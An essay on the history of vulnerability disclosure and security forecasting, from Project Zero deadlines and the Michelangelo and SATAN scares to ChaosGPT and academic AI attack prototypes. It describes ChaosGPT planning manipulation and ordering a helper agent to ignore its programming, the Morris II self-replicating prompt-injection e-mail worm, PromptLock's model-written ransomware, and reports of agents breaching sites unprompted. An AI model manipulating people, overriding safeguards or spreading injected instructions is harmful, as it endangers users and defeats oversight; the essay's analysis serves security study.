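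Waiting for a patch without a deadline brings back the old problem, because the vendor can take as long as it likes. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and publishes the flaw if they miss the deadline. Since 2021, when a vendor meets the deadline, the team has waited a further 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. These rules distinguish the time a vendor needs to write a patch from the time users need to install it, which earlier arguments had often confused. Only more time to install patches would have helped against the three worms.

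The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, was first published in 2014. It covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should handle reports internally. Neither sets one deadline for everyone. By the time the standards appeared, it was no longer disputed that finders should normally tell the vendor first and that vendors should respond.

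### Do published details raise attacks?

A few worm outbreaks cannot show the average effect of publication. Several groups have tried to measure that effect, and their results depend a good deal on what they counted.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to count attacks on individual flaws before and after disclosure and patching. On average, flaws that were public and patched drew more attacks than flaws that were secret or public but unpatched. When the vendor's patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. This supports Granick's claim that attackers learn about flaws from patches. But decoys mostly catch attackers who scan widely, and may miss someone using a secret flaw against one chosen victim.

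Arora and other colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. This is the strongest quantitative support for what the founders of full disclosure believed, but it measures how quickly vendors release patches, not how quickly users install them.

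Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before anyone disclosed it. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, which supports Schneier's warning that a flaw is not safe just because nobody has publicized it. After disclosure, attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times, though this figure comes from a small set of flaws that attackers had already found worth using. The increase also combines the effects of the announcement, the patch and any exploit that followed, so it can't be attributed to published code.

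Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) came closest to comparing the two policies. They used intrusion alerts from firms whose networks were monitored by a security company, and compared flaws released through full disclosure with those released through more limited channels. Under full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks did not change. The difference was larger when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy. The people who found the flaws chose how to release them, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. The alerts also cover only attacks that someone had already written a rule to detect.

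Together, the four studies suggest that publishing details of a vulnerability leads to earlier attacks, but the evidence that it leads to additional attacks is weaker. None of them separates the effect of publishing a working exploit from that of publishing a good description of the flaw, which is what Culp and his critics disagreed about.

### The shrinking interval

Defenders now have much less time to patch flaws before attacks begin. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, studied flaws that attackers began using only after a patch was released. The first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. The company VulnCheck reported that 32% of the flaws that became known to be under attack in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were publicly listed, up from about 24% in 2024.

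Both companies counted only the small minority of flaws that somebody had attacked, so the figures do not mean that a typical flaw is attacked within days. VulnCheck's share also includes flaws that attackers had found themselves, where no rule about publication could have helped. Neither set of figures shows how much of the change came from AI. The fall to five days was complete by the end of 2023, before LLM agents could do much of this work.

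Project Zero changed its practice again in July 2025, when it began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product are affected and when the deadline expires. The announcements include no technical details. This time it wanted companies whose products contain a shared component to pass on fixes faster after the component's maker releases them. The 90-day deadline did not change.

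If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within a day, the extra 30 days before the details are published protect users only from people who cannot do that themselves. LLM agents that can read a patch and write the exploit would leave fewer such people. A researcher who withholds exploit code would then give users less time to patch than Litchfield could have in 2002, and users' security would depend more on vendors installing fixes for them.

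## Three public warnings and what followed: Michelangelo, SATAN and fast worms

Litchfield's warning about unpatched SQL Servers came true within six months. Other public warnings about dangerous code have been much less accurate. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is easy for the Michelangelo virus of 1992, harder for the network scanner SATAN in 1995, and most instructive for a 2002 paper about worms that nobody had yet written.

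### Michelangelo

The Michelangelo virus infected IBM-compatible PCs through floppy disks. If someone started an infected PC on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk with random data. It first turned up in New Zealand in early 1991. In January 1992, newswires reported that the manufacturer Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected computers, and press coverage grew.

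The figure most people heard was five million infected machines. George Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't* attributes it to John McAfee, who ran a leading anti-virus company. McAfee based it on a study in which the virus had infected 15% of the computers at 600 sites. If those sites had come to an anti-virus company for help, they were not representative of computers elsewhere.

McAfee later said he had told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". But according to *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a chronology of the coverage, he told a television audience on 2 March that over a million systems were infected, and gave no lower figure. In January he had said there were about 6,000 infection reports the previous year, each from a site that might have one infected machine or 100. Even if every site had 100, the total would be only 600,000.

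| Forecaster | Forecast of infected machines | Nearest count or estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| John McAfee | 50,000 to 5 million worldwide | About 10,000 damaged, by his own estimate |
| Central Point Software, a competitor | Up to 5 million worldwide | A few thousand, traced by reporters |
| Klaus Brunnstein, University of Hamburg | 25% of PCs in the United States | AT&T lost data on two of about 250,000 PCs |
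| Charles Rutstein, National Computer Security Association | No more than 10,000 worldwide | A few thousand, traced by reporters |

The counts are rough too. The reporters' count of a few thousand included 2,400 machines at a New Jersey college, but only 400 machines there had any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo. McAfee counted calls from victims and guessed that they were 5% of the total, so his estimate of 10,000 came from about 500 calls.

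Most reporters used the largest estimate available. Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) both circulated the figure of five million internationally, often without saying that the source sold anti-virus software. The Washington Post questioned such figures on 17 February, but later ran a headline about a deadly virus the day before it was due to strike. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal were more restrained. AP changed its tone on 4 March after angry virus experts telephoned, and its deputy business editor later said that quoting the five million figure was "our big oversight".

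Anti-virus companies gained customers and publicity. Shops sold out of their products, and Symantec ran a full-page advertisement and gave away a program that removed only Michelangelo. But McAfee said the scare had cost him money, because people who had not paid for his software phoned for help. Peter Tippett played down the threat even though he ran an anti-virus company at the time, telling AP that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch the virus.

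### Did the scare prevent the damage?

On 6 March McAfee said that damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions. California's computer information manager also thought the state would have had serious problems without the hype.

Precautions could explain the whole difference between five million infected machines and 10,000 damaged ones only if 499 of every 500 infected machines escaped damage. Some were switched off that day, but the owners of most of the others would have had to find the virus within a few weeks. A warning that works this way leaves evidence, because people who check their machines find the infections.

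*Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) uses IBM's records of virus reports from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. In the two weeks before 6 March, reports rose to a record level because so many people were checking. Even then, there was well under one incident per 1,000 PCs for all viruses combined, though an incident could involve several machines. People found Stoned, the most common virus at the time, about three times as often as Michelangelo. IBM's researchers had estimated that on 6 March Michelangelo would destroy data on about as many machines as would have an ordinary disk failure.

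These companies were better protected than most homes, so infections may have been more common elsewhere, but it is hard to believe they were common enough to reach Brunnstein's 25%.

The Michelangelo scare did some good. For a few months afterwards, IBM received fewer virus reports because people had removed viruses of all kinds while looking for Michelangelo. White, Kephart and Chess still thought people had spent too much time and money relative to the risk. Rutstein, who had called the threat overhyped, thought the hype was justified if it saved one critical machine in a hospital. He may have been right about the publicity, but his argument doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

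### The WildList

The bad forecasts also damaged trust in later ones. By late 1993, according to Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993), people saw the anti-virus industry's predictions as self-serving at best. Users needed a way to tell which viruses were actually infecting computers.

Joe Wells, a virus specialist who later worked at IBM, had been collecting such information since 1991 and began publishing the WildList in July 1993, as he recalled in *Mapping and understanding extinction patterns for viruses and worms over 15 years*. Contributors could report a virus only if they had received a sample from a real incident and identified it. The main list contained viruses reported by at least two contributors, and a second list contained those that a single contributor had seen at more than one site.

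The February 1995 edition, which Virus Bulletin has preserved as *The WildList* (1995), had 106 viruses on the main list and 197 altogether, though researchers knew of thousands of viruses for the same type of computer. Similarly, in IBM's records, fewer than 10% of known viruses ever appeared in an incident, and ten viruses caused more than two-thirds of incidents.

Michelangelo was the only virus that all 16 contributors had reported, but it was not among the ten most common viruses in IBM's records for the year to mid-1995. Wells had warned readers that the list did not measure how common a virus was, since a virus can reach every continent and still be rare. From such a list, a reporter in 1992 could have learned that Michelangelo was a real threat, but not whether it had infected 10,000 machines or five million.

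Vesselin Bontchev, a contributor to the WildList, criticised it in *The WildList—Still Useful?* (1999), arguing that users mostly reported viruses their software could not remove. His colleague Alan Solomon had tested this with Cascade, an old virus that people had stopped reporting. When Solomon released a version of his anti-virus program that could not remove Cascade, many people reported it. Bontchev also described the Groov virus, which sent a message to his employer whenever it copied itself. He inferred from those messages that Groov had infected tens of thousands of machines, but only two people had sent in a report with a sample.

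The list was also slow. Bontchev wrote that a new virus took at least a month to appear on it. *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) found that each edition described what had been spreading 40 to 70 days earlier. In May 2007, only 11 of the list's 84 named contributors reported anything. The list had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, while Marx and Dessmann's laboratory was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. Those numbers are not directly comparable, since one family of malware can produce thousands of different files. But the list left out most of what criminals were then using, because it covered only programs that copied themselves. It also excluded Code Red and Slammer, which ran in memory.

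In *The wild WildList*, Landesman (2007) admitted many of these faults but thought the list was still worth having. Criminals were selling fake anti-virus programs, and certificates based on the list gave ordinary users some way to recognise a real one. According to the security company Cyren, an extended version of the list issued in August 2011 dropped the requirement that listed programs copy themselves.

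### SATAN

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, examined computers over a network and listed their weaknesses without breaking in. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it for free on the Internet on 5 April 1995. It looked for well-known problems, many of them configuration mistakes, and explained how to correct each one.

On the day SATAN was released, The Independent said it would put "enormous power into the hands of malicious hackers". It also quoted an industry newspaper that compared the release to mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes. The publisher O'Reilly attributed a very similar line to the Oakland Tribune. Two days later, in *A Look at SATAN*, written for the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, John Fisher (1995) said the tool was guaranteed to have a large impact on Internet security. He thought the safety of any system would depend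 on who used SATAN on it first.

Farmer and Venema expected both kinds of use and called the program a two-edged sword in their announcement, *What SATAN Is* (1995). They argued that intruders had long exploited these problems and already had more capable tools. Farmer and Venema had such tools too but did not release them. In a message that Dietz (1995) included in *Satan-where to find it*, Venema added that they had not built the most intrusive level of scan, which would have broken into systems.

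Christopher Klaus saw no reason for controversy, because his own scanner had been public for two years and early copies of SATAN were already circulating among intruders. Klaus had an interest in playing down a rival product, since he worked for Internet Security Systems, whose firewalls the Witty worm later attacked. Fisher thought the public version of Klaus's scanner was not particularly powerful, whereas SATAN was stronger and had a point-and-click interface. SATAN therefore probably helped novices more than expert intruders, who gained little from it.

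Defenders had several weeks' notice of the release. Farmer and Venema gave the program to selected experts on 24 February and to selected major sites on 15 March, when they also planned to publish the documentation. There was no single vendor to warn, because many of the problems lay in how administrators had set up their machines. Publishing the documentation first gave those administrators three weeks to fix the problems. CERT studied a pre-release copy and issued an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the release. Fisher's team wrote a free program, Courtney, that detected SATAN's scans.

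Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the project, according to The Independent's *InternetWorld Diary*. The diary reported that visitors to a trade show later in April were still undecided about the tool. O'Reilly later sold a handbook for administrators who used it. *Was it… SATAN?*, a retrospective on an Association for Computing Machinery blog, describes SATAN as an early vulnerability scanner and clearly a good thing for administrators.

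This is good evidence that administrators found SATAN useful, but weak evidence about intruders. The later accounts don't describe the catastrophe that newspapers had imagined. But nobody had said how many break-ins to expect, or by when, so the warnings can't be checked against a count. Fisher predicted a large impact that could be good or bad, so no outcome could prove the prediction wrong.

### Worms that spread in minutes

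A few weeks after Code Red, Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that a more efficient worm could attack every vulnerable machine in about 15 minutes, as Science News reported. On 16 August 2001 Stuart Staniford, who ran a security company, announced a variant that he thought could do it in under 30 seconds. He suggested in *Flash Worms* (Staniford, 2001) that readers could expect something of the kind "in the next year or two". Staniford, Vern Paxson and Weaver (2002) then set out the full argument in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*.

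They built a mathematical model and a simulator, but no worm. For the model, let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that a worm has infected, and *K* the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The share then grows at the rate

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

The factor *a* is there because more infected machines do more searching. The factor (1 − a) is there because, as the worm spreads, more of the vulnerable machines it finds already have it. Growth is therefore exponential at first and levels off when few victims remain. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

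a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here *T* is the time at which the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. How steeply the curve rises depends only on *K*.

Staniford and his co-authors fitted this curve to Code Red's probes of one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got a *K* of about 1.8. They then simulated worms in a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines. They checked the simulator with a worm slightly faster than Code Red, which followed the model's curve. A hypothetical worm with faster scanning and a better search strategy infected nearly all the machines in about 15 minutes. The 30-second figure came from a separate calculation with more assumptions.

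They also predicted that people would respond too slowly, because researchers still identified new worms by e-mailing one another, which took hours. They called for automatic detection and a computing equivalent of the US Centers for Disease Control.

Slammer arrived 17 months after Staniford's post and infected most of its victims within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues, who included all three forecasters, found that its spread fitted the same equation until its traffic overloaded the networks. Each copy initially found about seven victims a minute, compared with 1.8 an hour for Code Red. The forecasters helped judge their own prediction, but they used traffic records from several separate networks. They also correctly predicted that people would react too late to limit the infection.

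"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" was less accurate about how a worm would become so fast. Slammer used none of the paper's cleverer strategies. It searched at random, as Code Red had, but sent out scans about 40 times as fast as the quickest worm in the paper's simulation. It also did not bear out the paper's larger warning that attackers could control a million machines or more, perhaps in a war.

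The 30-second forecast has less evidence behind it. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) wrote in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time. Their new estimate was about half a second, but it also came from a simulation.

Publishing the paper could have helped attackers, since it discussed the designs at length. Slammer's author evidently didn't need those designs, and Witty's author probably didn't use one of them, a prepared list of targets.

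### Why the worm forecast held

McAfee and the worm researchers both extrapolated from a sample. McAfee reached his figure of five million by assuming that 600 sites resembled the rest of the world, much as reporters in 1988 had assumed that the Internet resembled MIT. Staniford and his co-authors explained why a worm would spread at a certain rate, measured that rate for a real worm, and calculated what would happen at a higher rate. Other people could check each step, and data from Slammer could have contradicted the equation.

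Their prediction was also easier to get right. A single fast worm was enough to prove that such worms were possible, while McAfee's forecast depended on a particular number of machines being infected. A claim that something could happen is hard to refute unless it has a deadline, and the paper gave none. Staniford's forecast is impressive because he did give one, a "year or two", although only in a passing remark.

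Good measurements also led to a sound forecast for Michelangelo. IBM's researchers expected few losses because they had records of how often people found the virus. Rutstein's ceiling of 10,000 was also close to the truth. Reporters who wanted a reliable number could have asked each forecaster how many infected machines people had actually found.

The same kind of measurement can help show whether a warning worked. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, Staniford and his co-authors found that *K* had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7. The worm had not changed, so they inferred that people had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in 11 days. For SATAN, someone could have scanned the same networks before the documentation came out and again on the day of the release. Michelangelo allowed a second test because it would strike again on 6 March 1993 at any infected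 machine whose owner had ignored the warnings.

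## ChaosGPT, 2023

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer publicly ran ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity but with no means of doing so. Staniford and his co-authors, by contrast, had warned of a dangerous program without building one.

### How Auto-GPT worked

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards. A chatbot usually answers one request and waits for the next. Auto-GPT kept sending requests to one of OpenAI's language models, in a cycle:

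1. The user enters a name, a role and some goals.
2. The model replies with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and an action to take next.
3. The user approves the action.
4. The program carries it out, for example by searching the web or writing a file, and saves the result.
5. The model reads the result and proposes another action.

"Continuous mode" skipped the third step. AutoGPT's user guide recommends against this mode, calling it "potentially dangerous" because the agent may run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. The guide describes a setting that stops the agent after a chosen number of steps, and advises users to confine the agent to one folder unless it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

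Auto-GPT quickly became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it accomplished very little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* describes some people using it for market research, and many complaints that it lost track of its task, left work half-finished or got stuck in loops.

### Instructions, output and results

The maker of ChaosGPT posted a first video on 5 April 2023, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. The video showed the program starting in continuous mode, with the warning on the screen. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the program used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary paid service and was assigned the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The program could browse the web, read and write files, run code and start other GPT agents.

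In its first log entry, ChaosGPT proposed finding the most destructive weapons available. It searched the web and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then posted about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it also started a helper agent, again running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming and, when that didn't work, went back to searching the web.

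In the log shown in a second video, the program ranked its goals by what it could do with its existing resources and put manipulation first. Harrison Dupré quoted the new plan at length in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*. The program would read the comments on its tweets, reply to them, research manipulation techniques, and use social media to win people over. It also noted that its methods should be legal, to avoid complications.

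| Goal the maker set | What the program produced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy humanity | Web searches and notes about nuclear weapons | None |
| Establish global dominance | A log entry calling this inefficient | None |
| Cause chaos and destruction | A log entry calling this easy but not useful | None |
| Control humanity through manipulation | A four-step plan, tweets and replies | About 10,000 Twitter followers |
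| Attain immortality | Nothing that reporters described | None |

ChaosGPT's follower count is weak evidence that it was skilled at manipulation. Its Twitter account had 19 followers when Vice first wrote about it on 7 April and about 2,600 when Vice published *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* the following week. IFLScience later counted more than 7,000. Nearly all of them arrived after the press coverage began, and Harrison Dupré saw much more derision than praise in the comments. The program also tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", although its plan called for hiding its intentions.

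All of this comes from videos and tweets that the maker chose to publish. No independent observer watched the program run, and reporters could not tell how many attempts the maker had made or whether a person had written some of the tweets.

### Headlines about what the bot wanted

Eliaçık (2023), in *Meet ChaosGPT*, introduced the program as ChatGPT's "evil cousin", with plans to wipe out humanity and rule the world. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) had a similar headline, but the article explained that the program had no motives and was following its user's commands. It also printed the five goals in full, which shows where the apparent motives came from. Each goal had a one-sentence explanation. One stated that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction", and another that it viewed humanity as a threat to its own survival and to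 the planet.

BGR's *AI bot tweets out plan to ‘eliminate’ humanity* (2023) also said in its headline that the bot meant to save the Earth. But in the log passage that The Decoder quoted, the program planned to *claim* that people must destroy humanity to save the planet, because an emotional message would win them over. BGR reported a line of propaganda as the reason for the plan, and the maker's instructions had already supplied the idea behind it.

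The helper agent's refusal is the best evidence against inferring what the model wanted from its output. If The Decoder was right about the model, GPT-3.5 produced both the plans for destruction and the refusal to help with them, and the main difference seems to have been the role in its instructions. Treating the plans as proof that the model wanted to kill people would also mean treating the refusal as proof that it wanted peace.

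Some later accounts also made the experiment sound more technically accomplished than it was. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) stated that the project had "bypassed the AI's safety filters", but the reports from that April describe only one such attempt, the order to the helper agent, which failed. Anyone writing about ChaosGPT could check their account against a 25-minute video, whereas reporters during the Michelangelo scare had no count of infected machines to check a forecast against.

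### Joke, experiment or warning?

Many people took the videos as a joke, and the maker never had to say whether they were. On OpenAI's own forum, users in the thread *ChaosGPT* called them clickbait and "seriously entertaining and disturbing at the same time", and compared the program to a cartoon villain. Someone on Auto-GPT's chat server posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter disagreed.

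Others saw the demonstration as a harmless look at a new tool. The log showed step by step how an agent broke down a goal, and how badly it did so. One commenter called the planning "laughably bad" and became less worried about agents of this type, in the discussion below *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. That conclusion was reasonable for the agents of April 2023, but it depended on the model and the program around it, and developers were working on both. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?*, recalled the story that an early cinema audience fled from a film of an approaching train. The commenter pointed out that a filmed train can never hit anyone, whereas an agent like ChaosGPT was "only harmless for now".

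The third reading is about what people will ask an AI to do. Sceptics had long asked why an AI would try to destroy humanity, and Mowshowitz answered that "humans are going to tell it to do that". *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made the same point, noting that ChaosGPT was one of the first uses of Auto-GPT and that once an AI can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask for it.

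ChaosGPT proves that somebody will type such an instruction. It is weaker evidence that somebody will do so when the agent might succeed, because its maker had every reason to expect failure, and not everyone who plays with a harmless agent would want a dangerous one. The danger could still arise because a few among millions of users may really want the harm, or because others may keep treating an agent as a toy after it becomes capable of harm.

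### The unilateralist's curse

The Center for AI Safety called ChaosGPT an example of the "unilateralist's curse". The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), where it originally described people who mean well.

Suppose several people could each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if it would do more good than harm, but each judges this with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, most of them will see that and hold back. But it takes only one person who badly overestimates the benefit for the action to happen. If *p* is the chance that any one person makes that mistake, and *N* people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

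P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in estimating it, so each person's chance of acting, *p*, is about 16%. The chance that at least one person acts is about half with four people and about 97% with twenty, even though nobody is malicious or biased.

The Center for AI Safety was writing about "individual bad actors", who do not make this mistake. The same arithmetic applies if *p* is the chance that a user wants to do harm. If that chance is one in a million and an agent has ten million users, the chance that none of them wants to do harm is about one in 22,000. Bostrom and his colleagues' remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They can consult the others, accept a vote, or act only if they believe most of those able to act would approve. The last rule is close to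 Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that researchers ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. None of these rules restrains someone who wants to do harm, so the protection has to come from the model's refusals, the company that runs it, or defences around the target.

The original version is a much better fit for people who make dangerous demonstrations, possibly including the maker of ChaosGPT, who may have sincerely thought the experiment was harmless or useful. One LessWrong commenter wanted the maker prosecuted and hoped such stunts would become unacceptable before anyone could do damage with them. Another expected the demonstration to do "immense good for public awareness" and had felt afraid of AI for the first time while watching it.

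Bostrom and colleagues discuss an awkward objection to their principle, which is that history seems to contain many people who were right to act against the opinion of their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a fair vote might include the people affected as well as those able to act. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the objection as decisive. The history of security demonstrations gives some support to each side. Farmer and Venema released SATAN against loud opposition, and administrators came to value it, but Morris consulted none of the people whose machines his worm would slow down.

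### What the maker chose

The maker built very little of ChaosGPT, which combined Auto-GPT, an agent written by someone else, with a commercial model, a role and five goals. The maker also changed the program in some ways that the early reports don't describe. The maker published the videos and tweets, and the goals were readable on the screen, so anyone with Auto-GPT could have copied the experiment in a few minutes. The claim about what ChaosGPT could do was mostly in the title of the first video, which promised to empower GPT "with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity".

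ChaosGPT's maker did not warn anyone privately before publicizing it. There was no flaw to report, because Auto-GPT was working as its developers intended, and its continuous mode already carried a warning. The maker could still have asked OpenAI whether it objected, or told Twitter that an automated account would try to manipulate its users.

The decision to run ChaosGPT on the live Internet is the hardest to defend. The program had permission to execute code, and nobody approved its actions. Shoch and Hupp had worried enough about their worm at Xerox PARC to leave out the software for writing to disks. The maker of ChaosGPT apparently removed no capabilities, although a program that was only going to search the web and post tweets did not need to run code. The maker could have stopped the program from the keyboard, and OpenAI could have cut off its access to the model, but both safeguards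 depended on a person noticing trouble in time. In practice, the experiment was safe because the agent was too weak to do anything dangerous.

### Why the same act would look different now

That weakness has gone. Lee (2026) reported in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* that AI agents were taking part in coordinated cyberattacks on targets around the world. According to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report, OpenAI's agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites in at least four incidents without being told to. In the May case, the agent's task was simple data retrieval. ChaosGPT had got no further than posting on Twitter, despite explicit orders to destroy humanity. Researchers have also measured agents copying themselves between machines.

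Models now have more training against such requests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) predicts that this training will often make agents refuse users with malicious intent, much as the helper agent did in 2023. But one model's refusal protects nobody if the user can switch to one that complies. Using an open-weight model would also remove one of the two safeguards on ChaosGPT, which was OpenAI's ability to cut off access.

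One of the LessWrong commenters compared the experiment to rolling a boulder down a hill. The person who pushed it is guilty of manslaughter if it kills someone, and of reckless endangerment if it could have but didn't. On this view, guilt depends on whether the person should have known about the danger. In April 2023, the maker could defend the experiment by pointing out that the agent struggled to write a series of blog posts from a list. Someone who gave the same five goals to a leading agent today, with the same tools and no supervision, would not have that excuse, even if the agent refused or failed and the person meant it as a joke.

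How an agent pursues a destructive goal is still worth studying, and researchers can do so without the live Internet. They could use a closed network with imitation websites and accounts, and report how often the agent refused as well as how far it got. In 2023, Mowshowitz similarly suggested putting an agent in an online game to see whether it took over the game world. He added that if the game had human players, a capable enough agent might use its conversations with them to escape the game.

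## Academic attack prototypes: Morris II, PromptLock and AgentWorm

In March 2024, about a year after ChaosGPT, Stav Cohen of the Technion in Israel, Ben Nassi of Cornell Tech and Ron Bitton of the software company Intuit demonstrated an e-mail that could copy itself from one AI assistant to another. They named it Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. Unlike ChaosGPT's maker, they ran their experiment only in a controlled test system.

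### Morris II

Some e-mail programs use a language model to draft replies, and give it old messages from the user's mailbox as background. The model can mistake text in those messages for instructions, so an attacker may be able to control it just by sending an e-mail. This is called prompt injection. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described Morris II, a worm made of instructions that the model also copied into its own output, which carried them to the next person's assistant without anyone clicking on anything. Strictly, Morris II resembled the Melissa virus more than the 1988 Morris worm, because it did nothing until another program read it.

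The Morris II test system held 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five e-mails the model wrote, and it could add users' private data to those e-mails. The data went to other users along the chain and not back to the attacker, so the experiment demonstrated a leak rather than a complete theft. Elgan reported in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that the team used ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA but did not test any publicly available e-mail assistant, so the results don't show whether a product on sale at the time would have passed the message on.

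The team sent its paper to Google and OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*. Google did not comment, and OpenAI said it was working to make its systems more resistant. Raconteur reported that the team had alerted the developers of all three models. These companies could train their models to resist such instructions, but they could not change how somebody else's e-mail program stored messages or decided what to send. IT Brew (2024) reported that the researchers also gave the study and a demonstration exclusively to the magazine Wired.

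They released the paper, some code and a proposed defence called the Virtual Donkey, which checks whether a model's output is suspiciously similar to its input. In a later version of the paper, the defence caught every malicious message in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones.

The name attracted attention but invited a misleading comparison with the 1988 worm. IT Brew called Morris II "Another reboot from the ’80s", and Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* opened by noting that 35 years had passed since the original. Computing's *Experimental Morris II worm can exploit popular AI services to steal data* mentioned the researchers' wish to act as whistleblowers, but also warned of "havoc on a massive scale". Unlike the original, Morris II had a harmful payload but never left the test system. Nassi told Raconteur that it was too soon to estimate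 the threat accurately.

The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), has a subtitle about preventing the spread of such messages and calls the attack RAGworm. This framing describes the work better, though it would probably have attracted less press coverage.

### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025 the anti-virus company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. According to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025), ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov had found the program that morning on VirusTotal, a Google site that scans uploaded files for malicious code. ESET regularly searches the site for new threats. The company knew nothing about the program's origin except that the uploader was in the United States.

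Researchers at New York University (NYU) had uploaded the program. Md Raz, a doctoral student, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his team put it on VirusTotal during final testing. The team had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contains written instructions instead of the finished attack code found in ordinary ransomware. An open-weight model uses these instructions to write new code for each victim. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could carry out every stage of an attack without a person, how well it would choose its targets, and what traces it would leave. They tested two OpenAI models on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller,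 and planted ten sensitive files on each.

| | Personal computer | Company server | Industrial controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, smaller model | 78% | 72% | 38% |
| Sensitive files identified, larger model | 83% | 78% | 48% |
| Selected files successfully attacked, smaller model | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| Selected files successfully attacked, larger model | 91% | 98% | 100% |

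The models were worst at identifying the important files on the controller, which were often settings rather than private information. The larger model always encrypted files according to the chosen standard, while the smaller one did so in only one of eight successful runs. The samples that ESET found used the smaller model. In one case study, the larger model refused to help read out private data, but the program still encrypted the files and produced a less personal ransom note.

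These results show that a model can link the stages of an attack once the program is on a victim's computer. Raz and colleagues left out breaking in, spreading to other machines and evading security software. They estimated that a run would cost about $0.70 and predicted a fundamental change in the economics of extortion. But their estimate covers only the model's output, and a criminal would still have to pay for the parts they left out.

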